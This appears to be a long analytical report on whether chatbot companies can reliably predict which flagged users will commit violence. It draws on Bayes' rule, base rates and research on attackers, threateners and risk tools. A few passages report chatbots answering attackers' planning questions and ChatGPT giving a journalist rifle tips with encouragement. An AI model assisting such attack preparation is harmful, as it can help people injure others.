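Pollanen reads the evidence as showing that existing pretrial tools reach likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. At a 3 per cent base rate, a "high risk" label from such a tool is therefore wrong far more often than right. The hypothetical software and reviewers have a combined likelihood ratio of 9,000 × 80, or 720,000, which is still too low for the 25 per cent column.

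The bound applies to any method, including human judgement. It is Bayes' rule rearranged, as Pollanen more or less acknowledges by calling the relationship standard in epidemiology. It shows how strong the evidence has to be, but doesn't rule out evidence that strong. Pollanen uses the 50 per cent figure as an analogy with the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", not as a legal requirement.

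A company can't fix a low PPV just by recalibrating, which means adjusting the software's scores until they match observed frequencies. Suppose the software gives a group of users a score of 0.9 and only 0.2 per cent of them attack anyone. The company can make the score accurate by relabelling 0.9 as 0.002. But Pollanen proves that any adjustment that keeps users in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut-off unchanged, because the same people remain above the cut-off. Flagging fewer users by raising the cut-off can raise the PPV, but the software then usually misses more attackers.

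For the same reason, developers can mislead people by reporting only how well a tool ranks cases. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen harmless one. The base rate doesn't affect the AUC. Pollanen estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 could have a PPV of about 70 per cent when half of all cases are real, but about 10 per cent when only 3 per cent are real.

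Pollanen's other main result, the "Surveillance Ceiling", concerns tools that count risk markers, such as past arrests, and flag anyone with enough of them. In Pollanen's worked example, members of two groups are equally likely to commit a violent offence, but the police watch one group more closely, so its harmless members collect more markers. A harmless person has a 15 per cent chance of having each of ten markers in the less policed group and a 35 per cent chance in the more policed group. The tool catches 62.4 per cent of the real offenders in both groups, but its false-positive rate is 1.1 per cent in the less policed group and 14.8 per cent in the more policed one. With a base rate of 3 per cent, the PPV is 64 per cent for the less policed group and 11 per cent for the more policed one.

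According to the theorem, the more policed group has a lower likelihood ratio at every cut-off, so the best PPV such a tool can reach is lower for that group. A stricter cut-off for that group would not remove the disadvantage. The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. For instance, if real offenders in the more policed group also carry extra markers, the sixfold difference in PPV shrinks to about fivefold. Pollanen also looked at records from Broward County, Florida, where Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants on average and 2.9 times the false-positive rate. These figures fit the theorem, though Pollanen doesn't claim they prove surveillance was the cause.

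A chatbot company learns far more about some users than others. If its software works anything like a count of markers, a lonely person who tells the chatbot everything could be at a similar disadvantage to someone who lives on a heavily policed street.

### Flagged users are not average users

Nobody proposes sending the police to a random user, so the relevant starting point is the rate of attackers among users the hypothetical software has flagged, which is about 1 in 557, rather than 1 in 5 million. The reviewers already start from 1 in 557, which is why a likelihood ratio of 80 raises the probability that a user is an attacker to 12.6 per cent. Starting from the higher base rate of people who talk about killing, and then treating that talk as a further reason for alarm, would count the same evidence twice.

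A risk can be far above average and still be small. Livermore and colleagues supposed, for the sake of argument, that paranoid people kill five times as often as others. Locking up all paranoid people would still mean confining 199 harmless people for every killer. Locking up only those flagged by the 95 per cent accurate test would mean confining about ten harmless people for every killer. *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 review, describes a four-year study of more than 80,000 people. Those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm almost every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide as those who reported none, but even in this higher-risk group there were only about 10 suicides per 3,000 people.

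Jensen and colleagues make a more technical version of the objection, arguing that critics picture a crude system that classifies everyone once as a terrorist or an innocent. A better system would rank people, gather more data on the few at the top, and then score them again. In their simulation, people belong to groups of five, and 2 per cent of the groups are dangerous. The second pass averages each person's score with the scores of the people connected to them, so an innocent person who scored high by chance usually gets a lower score because their connections are innocent too. This raised accuracy substantially. When the system gathered data on connections only around the top 2 per cent, it was still moderately accurate and needed complete records for only about a tenth of the population.

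But they concede that the method would offer almost no advantage against "lone terrorists", who have no dangerous associates. They also warn that members of a group may share some innocent trait that makes the first pass wrong about all of them. Their staged approach could still help a chatbot company that can get outside evidence about a flagged user, but most of the gain in the simulation came from connections that a person doesn't reveal by chatting alone with a chatbot.

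### Long chats as evidence

Pretrial tools use a few facts from a criminal record. A user may write to a chatbot for months, and the transcript might be much stronger evidence than any checklist.

The odds formula supports this up to a point. When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. *Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* (Neuman, Cohen and Erez, 2021) converts odds to decibels, ten times their base-10 logarithm, so that evidence can be added instead. On that scale, prior odds of 1 to 5 million are −67, and evidence ten times as common among attackers as among others adds 10. On this account, seven independent pieces of such evidence are enough to overcome a base rate of 1 in 5 million, because they bring the total to +3, or odds of 2 to 1 that the user is an attacker.

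Neuman and colleagues tried the method on breakages in a paper-making machine, using samples where about 0.5 per cent of the records preceded a breakage. Of the 50 records with the highest scores, about 13 on average did precede one. Picking 50 records at random would have found about one such record in every four attempts. A paper machine is an easier subject than a person, though. The researchers distinguish events that are only rare from events that also look like everything around them. Credit card fraud is rare, but software can detect it because it leaves a strong signature. They think finding such a signature for people who attack alone is far from trivial.

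The seven pieces of evidence also have to be independent, and messages from one person rarely are. A man who has just lost his girlfriend may write seven frightening messages in an evening. If he is harmless, whatever led him to write the first probably led him to write the other six, so the seven together may be little more evidence than one. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, estimates that when observations made over time resemble their neighbours, the effective number of independent observations is roughly *k*/(2τ), where *k* is the number collected and τ measures how long the resemblance lasts. With a τ of 50, 1,000 observations are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

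More text also brings more coincidences. Pollanen imagines a system that monitors 1,000 attributes, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of matching an innocent person, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But any 15 of the 1,000 will trigger a flag, and an innocent person matches five on average. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226. If it monitored 2,000 attributes with the same rule, an innocent person would match ten on average, and by the same formula the system would flag about 83,000.

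A company can avoid that by raising the threshold for flagging users who write more. Pollanen's model covers only innocent people, so it gives a number of false alarms but not a likelihood ratio. It also describes a machine that counts matches, whereas a language model or a human reader can notice that the man with the gun is a fictional detective. One message that names a real victim, a weapon and a date may be stronger evidence than a thousand bitter ones. The reply is therefore sound in principle, but its practical value depends on how often attackers and harmless people each write such messages, which has to be measured.

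### Counting stalking, assault and suicide

Companies are trying to prevent other harms besides massacres. If a referral also counts as correct when the user was stalking someone, or would have committed an assault or suicide, the base rate is much higher.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, show how much the PPV can depend on the base rate. They calculated the PPV of a hypothetical algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10. For suicide within a year in the general population, where the base rate is 0.01 per cent, the PPV is 0.1 per cent. Among people who have just left hospital after harming themselves, 2 per cent die by suicide within a year, and the PPV is 17 per cent. For repeat self-harm among those same patients, where the base rate is 16 per cent, the PPV is 66 per cent.

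The comparison assumes a likelihood ratio of 10 throughout, which a real system might not achieve. Software designed to detect people planning massacres could be much worse at detecting stalkers, who may never mention killing anyone. Because it would miss many of them, widening the definition of harm can raise the PPV while sharply lowering sensitivity.

Requiring harm to be imminent lowers the base rate, because fewer people do something in a month than in a year. Spittal and colleagues use figures showing that 6.5 per cent of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1 per cent within four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, the PPV falls from 58 to 30 per cent. OpenAI's published criterion for a referral is an imminent risk, so a company that used this criterion but counted any harm in the following year as a correct prediction would overstate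 its accuracy.

Widening the definition is reasonable as long as the company says which harm it means. Suppose that, of the 1,000 non-attackers whom the invented company referred, 300 were stalking or beating someone. Its PPV would be 39 per cent for any of these harms but still 12.6 per cent for attacks. The company can't use the 39 per cent to justify sending an armed team that only the danger of an attack would warrant. Including suicide in the definition is even harder to justify, because OpenAI's criteria for calling the police leave out self-harm.

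### Attacks that a referral prevents

When a police visit stops a user who would have killed someone, the referral was correct, but his record looks the same as that of a man who was only angry. A company's referrals therefore appear less accurate when they prevent more attacks.

Suppose the police stop half of the 144 real attackers in the invented example. Seventy-two of the 1,144 people referred go on to attack someone, so the apparent PPV is 6.3 per cent, half the true figure. If the police stop all of them, the apparent PPV is zero. In general:

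apparent PPV = true PPV × (1 − share of attacks prevented)

Nobody can calculate the true positive predictive value (PPV) from the apparent one without knowing what share of attacks were prevented, and later events don't reveal that share. A company that trained its software on these outcomes would make things worse by training it to classify people the police had stopped in time as harmless.

Pollanen calls the equivalent problem in pretrial detention the strongest objection to the paper's analysis. Researchers measure violence among defendants whom judges release, and detention may have prevented crimes by the rest. Pollanen answers that a judge needs to know the risk if a defendant goes free, which is what the records of released defendants show. This answer is only partly convincing, because judges presumably release the safer defendants. Pollanen accepts this and says it makes the analysis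 more conservative, but it does the opposite. If the true base rate is higher than the observed one, the paper overstates how hard it is to predict violence.

The paper's numerical check is more persuasive. Doubling the base rate from 3 to 6 per cent cuts the likelihood ratio needed for a 50 per cent PPV from 32 to about 16, still well above the 2 to 6 that existing tools reach. Pollanen also cites research by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. Adding that much prevented violence to the base rate would still leave the tools short of a 50 per cent PPV.

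No such estimate carries over to chatbot referrals, but referrals can't prevent more attacks than would have happened without them. In the invented example, 200 users would attack someone if nobody intervened. Even if all of them were among the 1,144 people referred, the PPV could not exceed 17.5 per cent. A claim that half of the referrals had stopped a killer would imply 572 prevented attacks in a population with only 200 future attackers. A real company could estimate a rough ceiling from the number of attacks by its users in the years before it began making referrals, although that number would be small and would vary a good deal from year to year.

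Another clue comes from people who escape an intervention. Livermore and colleagues cite US Senate testimony that psychiatric patients who left hospital against staff advice adjusted to life outside about as well as patients the hospital chose to release. This suggests that the staff were holding many people who posed no special danger. For chatbot companies, a similar group is the users whom reviewers seriously considered reporting but did not. No police visit changed what these users did next, but they are probably less dangerous on average than reported users, so their record would understate the risk that reported users pose.

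## Studies of attackers and of people who make threats

A reviewer at a chatbot company wants to know how often people who write threatening things go on to attack someone. Most research on attackers instead measures how often people who attacked someone had first said or done something alarming. This share is the warning sign's sensitivity, and researchers find it by working backwards from a killing to the killer's diaries, messages and friends. To find what share of people who show the sign will attack, researchers have to start with people who have made threats and follow them, sometimes for a decade. Bayes' rule connects the two figures, but using it requires knowing the base rate.

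### Looking back from attacks

US Secret Service researchers began by studying assassins. In *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, Fein and Vossekuil (1998) examined all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent American between 1949 and 1996. The targets included presidents, judges, business executives and entertainers. None of the 43 people who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand. But about two-thirds of the 83 had told relatives, friends or colleagues what they were considering, or had written about it in a journal.

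The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) covers 41 attacks on American schools from 2008 to 2017. The researchers had enough information to analyse the behaviour of 35 attackers, and 27 of these (77 per cent) had threatened their targets or shared their intention to attack. Nineteen did so within two days of the attack, 13 of them within the last hour. A company that takes from Friday afternoon to Tuesday morning to report a threat, as Anthropic did in August 2026, would report warnings like these too late. It might have had earlier chances, since 14 of the attackers had been worrying people for more than a year.

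*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) is an FBI report on 63 people who opened fire in public places between 2000 and 2013, based almost entirely on police case files. On average, each shooter had shown four or five behaviors that worried someone, and 35 of the 63 (56 per cent) had leaked an intent to commit violence. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 had done so, compared with about half of the adults.

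Meloy and O'Toole (2011) collected earlier figures of this kind in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*. They acknowledged that the research was weak because definitions varied, some samples were whichever cases the researchers could get, and none of the studies had a control group.

| Attackers | Number | Revealed the intent to others or in writing | Threatened the target directly |
|---|---|---|---|
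| Attackers and near-attackers of public figures (Fein and Vossekuil) | 83 | About two-thirds | Fewer than 10%, and none of the 43 who attacked |
| Adult mass murderers (Meloy and O'Toole) | 30 | 67% | 20% of those without psychosis, none of those with it |
| Adolescent mass murderers (Meloy and O'Toole) | 34 | 58% | More than half |
| Active shooters (Silver and colleagues) | 63 | 56% | 55% of the 40 who had a target, counting confrontations |
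| School attackers (U.S. Secret Service) | 35 | 77%, counting direct threats | No separate figure |

The figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted as leakage. In O'Toole's 2000 study of school shooters, every one of them had leaked, but her definition at the time included innuendo, poems and doodles. A definition that wide will cover nearly every attacker, but also many teenagers who draw guns and have no plans to attack anyone.

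### How common the same signs are in everyone else

Silver and colleagues call their study "purely descriptive" and warn readers not to use it as a checklist. They compared the shooters with the general population only on mental health and suicidal behaviour. They found leakage in 56 per cent of the shooters but give no comparison figure, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for leakage from their study.

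Suicidal behaviour is the only sign for which a rough likelihood ratio can be calculated. Twenty-one of the 63 shooters, or 33 per cent, had considered or attempted suicide in the year before the attack. In a national survey that the FBI researchers cite, 4 per cent of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 8, but it could be as high as 19, because the researchers could not tell from the files whether another 28 shooters had been suicidal. This is real evidence, but 4 per cent of American adults is about 10 million people, and almost none of them will shoot anyone.

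In 1966, a student told a university psychiatrist in Texas during a single session that he had fantasised about going up the campus tower with a deer rifle and shooting people. Five months later he did it and killed 14. The psychiatrist had not reported the remark. According to Meloy and O'Toole, he defended his decision by saying that other students often said similar things. He was in effect estimating, from his clinical experience, that treating such remarks as threats would produce many false positives.

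The shooters in the FBI study were also unusual. The FBI had identified 160 active shooters, and the researchers kept only those with detailed files whose attacks did not look spontaneous. These attacks killed more people than the ones left out and ended more often in the shooter's suicide. People who plan an attack have more to reveal than people who lose their temper, so the 56 per cent probably overstates how often active shooters in general leak. The Secret Service's figures, however, may be too low, because it counted a behaviour only where it found evidence of it and so missed any remark that nobody remembered.

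Studies of foiled plots have a different bias, because they include only plots that somebody discovered. They miss a pupil who tells no one and then loses his nerve. Rave Mobile Safety's *U.S Secret Service Analysis Shows Plots Against Schools Shared Ahead of Time* summarises a later study of 67 planned school attacks, 50 of which were discovered because the pupils had communicated their plans.

The findings also may not hold from one generation to the next. Fein and Vossekuil listed fame among the main motives of people who attacked public figures. Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, written to update their work, covers 56 later attacks and reports that the wish for fame was virtually absent.

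The retrospective studies establish fairly well that many attackers reveal their intentions beforehand and that the people who hear them rarely call the police. In the FBI's cases, no bystander reported this leakage to law enforcement. The Secret Service found classmates who had taken a threat as a joke, or who dismissed it because the attacker had made threats before and never acted on them. Those classmates were relying on an informal base rate, and they would have been right about most boys who talk that way. A chatbot company lacks two common motives for keeping quiet, friendship with the user and fear of him, but unlike a classmate, it has never met him.

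### Making a threat and posing one

A person makes a threat by telling someone that he intends to do harm, for example by ringing his old manager and shouting that he will kill him. A person poses a threat if his behaviour suggests that he is thinking about an attack, planning it or acquiring the means. A man who finds out when the office car park empties and buys a rifle poses a threat even if he says nothing. Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues draw this distinction in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts* because police and the public tend to confuse the two.

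Someone planning an attack has a practical reason not to announce it to the target. As Silver and colleagues point out, a written threat brings police and tighter security. Of the 22 shooters who had threatened or confronted their targets, 21 did so in person and three in writing or electronically.

Direct threats can be useful evidence, even if the cases of the assassins suggest otherwise. Meloy and O'Toole report that 7 per cent of attackers and near-attackers had made a direct threat. If, for illustration, one American in 100,000 threatens a public figure in a given year, direct threats would be 7,000 times as common in that group as in the general public. A threat would then be strong evidence, but an agency that waited for one would still miss 93 per cent of the people it was looking for.

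*Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2007) summarizes research on odd or menacing letters to politicians and celebrities. The researchers mostly concluded that a threat makes no difference to the risk of violence or even lowers it. For example, a person who writes to an actor about their imaginary marriage may be more likely to turn up at the actor's home than one who writes that he hates the actor and hopes he dies. So a threat can distinguish a letter writer from the general public and still be useless for deciding which letter writer to visit. Chatbot reviewers face the same problem when they choose among flagged users, because the software has already discarded the ordinary conversations.

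Threat assessors focus mainly on what a person is doing. Vossekuil and colleagues list the questions assessors ask, including what the person wants, what he has lost recently, how desperate he is, whether he has taken steps towards an attack, and whether his actions fit his words. Assessors check the answers with relatives, colleagues and records, and don't match the person to a profile. In 1975 the accepted profile of a presidential assassin was a slightly built, foreign-born, unemployed man between 20 and 40. The woman who shot at President Ford in San Francisco that year was American-born, in her mid-forties, and worked full-time as an accountant.

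### Following threateners forward

Warren and colleagues studied all 668 people whom courts in Victoria, Australia, convicted of making threats to kill in 1993 and 1994. They traced 613 of them and looked up their later convictions after ten years.

| Outcome within ten years | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for any violent offence | About 272 | 44% |
| Further offence against the person originally threatened | 85 | 14% |
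| Homicide | 19 | 3.1% |
| Attempted murder | 8 | 1.3% |
| Killing of the person originally threatened | 5 | 0.8% |
| The threatener's own suicide | 16 | 2.6% |

The 44 per cent figure covers convictions for any violent offence, which could include a pub fight nine years later with someone the threatener had never met. The 3.1 per cent figure covers only homicide, which is closer to what a chatbot company is trying to prevent. Killing the person named in the threat is closer still, and fewer than one in 100 did that.

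Nineteen of the 613 people killed someone over the ten years, which averages about one in 320 a year, or one in 3,900 a month. The risk is presumably higher in the weeks after a threat, but Warren and colleagues don't say when the killings happened. OpenAI's criterion for a referral is an imminent risk, so even the homicide figure overstates the relevant danger by a large but unknown factor.

Even so, the researchers put the homicide rate among people who made threats at more than 100 times what chance would predict, and they wrote the paper partly to rebut the view that people who threaten don't act. They also describe an older study by MacDonald that followed 100 psychiatric patients who had threatened to kill. After five years, three had committed homicide and four had killed themselves.

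Some of the 613 had threatened somebody while committing a more serious crime. Among those who were not sent to prison, 33 per cent of the 207 people whose threat was their main or only offence were later convicted of violence, compared with 50 per cent of those who had also committed a more serious offence. The homicide rates in these two groups were nearly the same, at 2.4 and 2.7 per cent, but they are based on five and eight killers, so a few more or fewer cases would change the comparison.

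One result was that people with no earlier convictions were more likely to become violent than people who had them, the opposite of what criminologists usually find. Researchers should replicate this before anyone relies on it. If it holds, a clean record is poor reassurance about someone who has just made a frightening threat. When Anthropic's security employee learned that the person behind the Oklahoma refund threat had a violent history, he took it as a reason to believe the threat, as most people would have.

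The suicides deserve more attention in arguments about referrals. *The duality of risk from threats* examined 757 Australians known to health services or the courts for threatening to kill someone else. Eleven per cent died during the follow-up, more than half of them by suicide (about 6 per cent of the whole group). These two studies suggest that a user who threatens to kill someone belongs on both OpenAI's route for harm to others and its route for self-harm.

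### Why the rates differ between groups

Only a small share of threats lead to a conviction. Under Victorian law a threat to kill was an offence only if it frightened the victim, and a conviction also required the victim to go to the police and the police to lay a charge. In the crime surveys that Warren and colleagues cite, between 1.5 and 2 per cent of people said that someone had threatened them in a frightening way in the past year, and only about 30 per cent of those victims told the police. In a state of roughly 4.5 million people, the survey rates of threats imply tens of thousands of victims a year, while the courts convicted 668 people in two years.

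Many of the surveyed threats were milder than a threat to kill, and the researchers say most complaints about death threats in Victoria ended in conviction. Still, if only one in ten equally frightening threateners were convicted, and none of the others killed anybody, the ten-year homicide rate would fall from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

The relationship between threatener and victim also matters. About three-quarters of the Victorian offenders had threatened partners, relatives, acquaintances or co-workers, and hardly any had threatened public figures. For another fifth, the police records did not show the relationship. Where the records showed how the threat was made, almost nine in ten offenders had made it verbally, and only five had used a letter. Meloy and O'Toole describe an "intimacy effect", in which a direct threat predicts violence better the closer the two people are. A former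 husband who knows where his wife parks and sees her when he collects the children can reach her more easily than a man 2,000 miles away can reach a senator he has written to.

Few people who show an inappropriate interest in a public figure attack one. Fein and Vossekuil wrote in 1998 that American police and security officers dealt with thousands of such people each year. Over the 48 years they studied, they counted 74 attacks and near-attacks, or about three every two years. If "thousands" meant only 2,000, then at most about one such person in 1,300 attacked or nearly attacked in a given year. That rate is too high if some attackers were unknown to the authorities beforehand. It may be too low as an estimate of how many would have attacked without intervention, because the officers presumably stopped some of them.

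Pupils' threats are likely to lead to killings less often than threats by convicted adults. A school can open a case over one sentence a teacher overheard in a corridor, so its files will hold many more jokes and moments of anger than a court's. Adults see the pupil every day and can keep him away from the child he threatened. School homicides are also rare, making up about 1 per cent of the killings of school-age Americans in 2015–2016. However, a pupil who means his threat can find his targets in the same building every school day.

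A flagged chatbot user may resemble any of these groups, depending on whom he threatens and who else hears about it. The Florida man who described killing his former girlfriend was also sending her photographs of guns, which puts him close to the Victorian sample. People who threaten Anthropic while using Claude look more like people who write angry letters to public figures, because they are in effect sending a direct threat to their target. If they typed a threat against anyone else, it would not reach that person.

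Most flagged users probably belong to neither group. Nobody else has heard what they said, so they have frightened nobody and no victim has gone to the police. Without outside evidence, the Victorian figure of 3 per cent is better treated as a rough upper limit for them than as an estimate.

### Whether a private chat is leakage

Meloy and O'Toole's definition of leakage requires a third party to receive the message, so a conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously qualify. The woman in Florida who told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office said she used AI like a diary, which has no third party.

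Meloy and O'Toole count diaries as leakage, such as the one in which Sirhan Sirhan wrote "RFK must die" for months before he killed Robert Kennedy in 1968. They limit the term to material that professionals could discover before the attack. That would usually exclude a notebook in a locked drawer but include a chat that a company scans, regardless of who the user thought was reading it.

There are reasons to doubt that the percentages carry over to what people type to an AI system. Meloy and O'Toole think people leak because they want excitement, power or attention, or because they can't contain their fear about what they are going to do. Several of these motives need an audience. Telling a friend also carries a risk of being stopped, which someone who thinks he is alone doesn't expect to face. Private statements may be more honest because there is nobody to impress, but far more people may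 also type them without meaning anything. The FBI's figures can't settle which effect is larger, because they draw mostly on what other people heard shooters say. Other people noticed worrying behaviour through something the shooter said aloud in 95 per cent of the cases, and through something online in 16 per cent.

Much of what attackers have typed to chatbots was what Meloy and O'Toole call "pathway" behaviour (researching, planning and preparing an attack) rather than leakage. The Las Vegas driver's questions about Tannerite are one example. The man accused of the Florida State University shooting asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest, according to logs obtained by a Tallahassee television station. About three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun. In Finland, a boy who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had made hundreds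 of chatbot queries over nearly four months, some about stabbing techniques and hiding evidence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says he also used the chatbot to refine a manifesto.

Pathway questions are difficult to interpret because hunters, novelists and nervous gun owners ask them too. A company that referred everyone who asked one would have referred the journalist Mark Follman, who reported the Florida and Finnish details in Mother Jones (2026). He asked ChatGPT how to stop an AR-15 rifle from jamming and added that he planned to practise "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time". ChatGPT gave him tips and some encouragement.

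Meloy and O'Toole advise against judging a single piece of leakage by itself. Chat logs may be unusually well suited to this advice, because one transcript can contain both a stated wish to hurt a named person and the questions someone would ask to carry it out. Each is fairly common on its own, but the companies could count how many harmless users produce both.

### What threat assessors have seen

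For his April 2026 article, Follman interviewed five leading threat assessors in the United States and Canada, most of whom spoke anonymously. They told him that serious cases involving chatbots were increasing. One with psychiatric expertise had seen about half a dozen such cases recently. He described insecure people who got technical information from a chatbot and, with it, "a feeling of power". Andrea Ringrose, an assessor in Vancouver, called the process "facilitated fixation". She said that vulnerable people looking for validation could now assemble, in minutes, a plan they could not have put together alone.

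These observations are informed, but like the retrospective studies, they start from known cases. Assessors meet people whom somebody has already reported, and in most of the half-dozen cases, the chats turned up only after an investigation had begun for other reasons. The assessors can say that some dangerous people use chatbots intensively, but not how many intensive users are dangerous. As more people take up chatbots, chatbot use would turn up in more threat cases even if it had no effect on anyone. One of Follman's sources also said that individual cases don't prove the technology can cause violence by itself.

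The assessors' experience is most helpful in showing what companies fail to see. Most of the half-dozen cases concerned possible violence at corporate workplaces, and AI companies generally promise business customers not to look at their chats except in rare circumstances. OpenAI had more than nine million users on business plans. Another assessor, with decades of experience, said that people often get around a ban and carry on, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did with her second account. In one recent case, a banned user later used a chatbot to produce threats and sent them to the victims from at least ten email addresses.

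The assessors mainly complain that companies decide alone whether to report a user, whereas on social media any stranger who sees an alarming post can report it. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, raises a similar worry about extremists, whom officials have learned to find through public posts and informants. An American law enforcement official told Follman that company staff worry about violence, then think about the consequences of a wrongful report and "talk themselves out of it". Michael German, the former FBI agent, answered that such monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often mishandled the reports they received.

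The Tumbler Ridge case gives some support to both of them. By June 2025 the local authorities knew facts about the future attacker that OpenAI could not have learned from her chats. She had been hospitalized involuntarily, she had started a fire at home in 2023 while on hallucinogenic mushrooms, and the police had at one point removed guns from the house. Officers who received her messages could have read them alongside that record, and the two together would have looked much worse than either alone. But the police already had the record, and they had returned the guns.

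Trained people with plenty of outside information also misjudge threats. Four of the 35 school attackers in the Secret Service's study had been reported to their school's threat assessment team. In one case, the team interviewed the pupil, his family, his classmates and his teachers, and an officer checked his home for weapons and found only paintball guns. The team learned that he had talked of his "dream of killing students", but rated him 4 on a scale from 1 (highest risk) to 5 (lowest). Because the Secret Service studied only cases that ended in attacks, it could not include pupils whom such teams had dissuaded from attacking or had rightly sent back to class.

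## Tests of risk tools, human reviewers and language models

The school team that rated a future attacker 4 out of 5 was badly wrong, but one mistake doesn't show how often such ratings are wrong. To find out, researchers have to score many people, wait, and check who became violent. They have done this mainly with offenders and psychiatric patients, among whom violence is common enough to measure.

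### Scoring offenders and patients

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled results for nine widely used tools. The studies followed 24,847 people in 13 countries for an average of four years, and about 24 per cent offended in that time. Some tools add up risk factors by a fixed formula. With others, an assessor works through a set list of factors and then judges whether the risk is low, moderate or high. An assessment typically takes a team of professionals many hours.

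The tools for predicting violence had a median AUC of 0.72, meaning they would rank a violent person above a non-violent one about 72 times in 100. They rated 92 per cent of the people who later committed violence as moderate or high risk, along with 64 per cent of those who did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

The median PPV was 41 per cent and the median base rate was 32 per cent, so an assessor who called everybody dangerous would have been right nearly as often. The tools were better at identifying safe people, since 91 per cent of those they rated low risk committed no violent offence. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using such tools alone to decide whom to detain or release.

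Ten years of further work seems to have changed little. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of patients leaving secure hospitals and found pooled AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72 for violent reoffending. They rated 49 of the studies at high risk of bias. Only nine studies reported figures such as sensitivity or PPV, so readers of most of the studies could not have worked out how many false alarms to expect.

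The H10, which is the ten items about a person's history in a longer tool called the HCR-20, had the highest of those AUCs. The full 20 items scored 0.69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chatbot companies seldom have a user's criminal or psychiatric history, so they lack information that these tools depend on heavily. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (Buchanan, 2008) points out that even with this information, tools that rely on past violence will miss most people who are violent for the first time.

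Buchanan found that reviews which allowed for base rates did not support clinicians' common belief that they predict better over short periods. Ogonah and colleagues likewise found no difference in AUC between follow-ups of under a year and much longer ones. Better short-term prediction would help a company that refers only imminent risks, but neither review tested predictions about the next few days.

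### Why a better tool can have a lower PPV

OxMIV is a web calculator for the risk of violent crime among people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. According to *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*, it identifies 62 per cent of future offenders and wrongly flags 6 per cent of everyone else. It separates the two groups far better than the tools in the 2012 review, but its PPV is 11 per cent, about a quarter of theirs.

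The difference comes from whom the researchers tested. OxMIV's developers used a national cohort of patients, and the published figures imply that only about 1 per cent of these patients committed a violent crime in the period studied. Buchanan shows the same effect with a single tool, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which had an AUC of 0.75 in one validation study.

| Tool | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Base rate | PPV |
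|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence tools (Fazel and colleagues) | 92% | 64% | 32% | 41% |
| VRAG, any violence in a year | 73% | 37% | 17% | 29% |
| VRAG, serious assault in six months | 73% | 37% | 3.6% | 7% |
| OxMIV, violent crime | 62% | 6% | About 1% | 11% |

At the 3.6 per cent base rate, a hospital using the VRAG would have to detain 15 patients to prevent one serious assault. Among the invented chatbot's billion users, a tool this accurate would flag 146 of the 200 attackers and 370 million other people. Its AUC would still be 0.75, because AUC does not depend on how rare attackers are.

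Catching more of the real cases hardly raises the PPV. Buchanan calculated that raising the VRAG's sensitivity by a fifth would reduce the number of people detained for each assault prevented only from 15 to 13. Cutting its false-positive rate from 37 to 10 per cent, with the same sensitivity, would reduce that number to about five.

Buchanan also raises the possibility that violence is partly random for each individual. If the same patients could live through the same year again, different ones might become violent. In that case no tool or reviewer could predict violence perfectly, however much they knew.

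### TRAP-18 and its samples

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is closer to what a chatbot company needs. J. Reid Meloy, who co-wrote the paper on leakage, developed this checklist to assess people who might carry out a terrorist attack alone. Eight of its 18 items are warning behaviours that tend to appear shortly before an attack, such as preparing for it, leakage, or a belief that violence is the only option left. The other ten are longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a failed career.

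The checklist has no numerical cut-off. Guldimann and Meloy (2020) explain in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* that a single warning behaviour calls for active management, which means interviewing the person and checking records. Longer-standing characteristics alone call for monitoring. If a private chat counts as leakage, which is one of the warning behaviours, then every user who seriously tells a chatbot about a planned attack would call for active management.

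Researchers have tested TRAP-18 on groups with a very high proportion of attackers. One study compared 33 attackers with 23 people whom the authorities had worried about and successfully managed. Another compared 30 violent American anti-government extremists with 28 who had committed only non-violent crimes, and TRAP-18 scores classified 75.9 per cent of them correctly. If the scores were equally accurate for both groups, about 77 per cent of the people they marked as violent were violent. In a caseload where one person in 100 was dangerous, the same accuracy would mean that about 3 per cent of the people marked as dangerous were dangerous.

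In *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025) reviewed research published up to the end of 2021 on six of these tools. They combined four studies of one tool, TRAP-18, and found a correlation of 0.62 between its score and violence. Established tools such as the HCR-20 and the VRAG reach only about 0.40 to 0.48, and the reviewers found the higher figure encouraging but also a reason for caution. One of the four studies found that TRAP-18 scores separated violent from non-violent people perfectly, but only two of its 44 participants had been violent.

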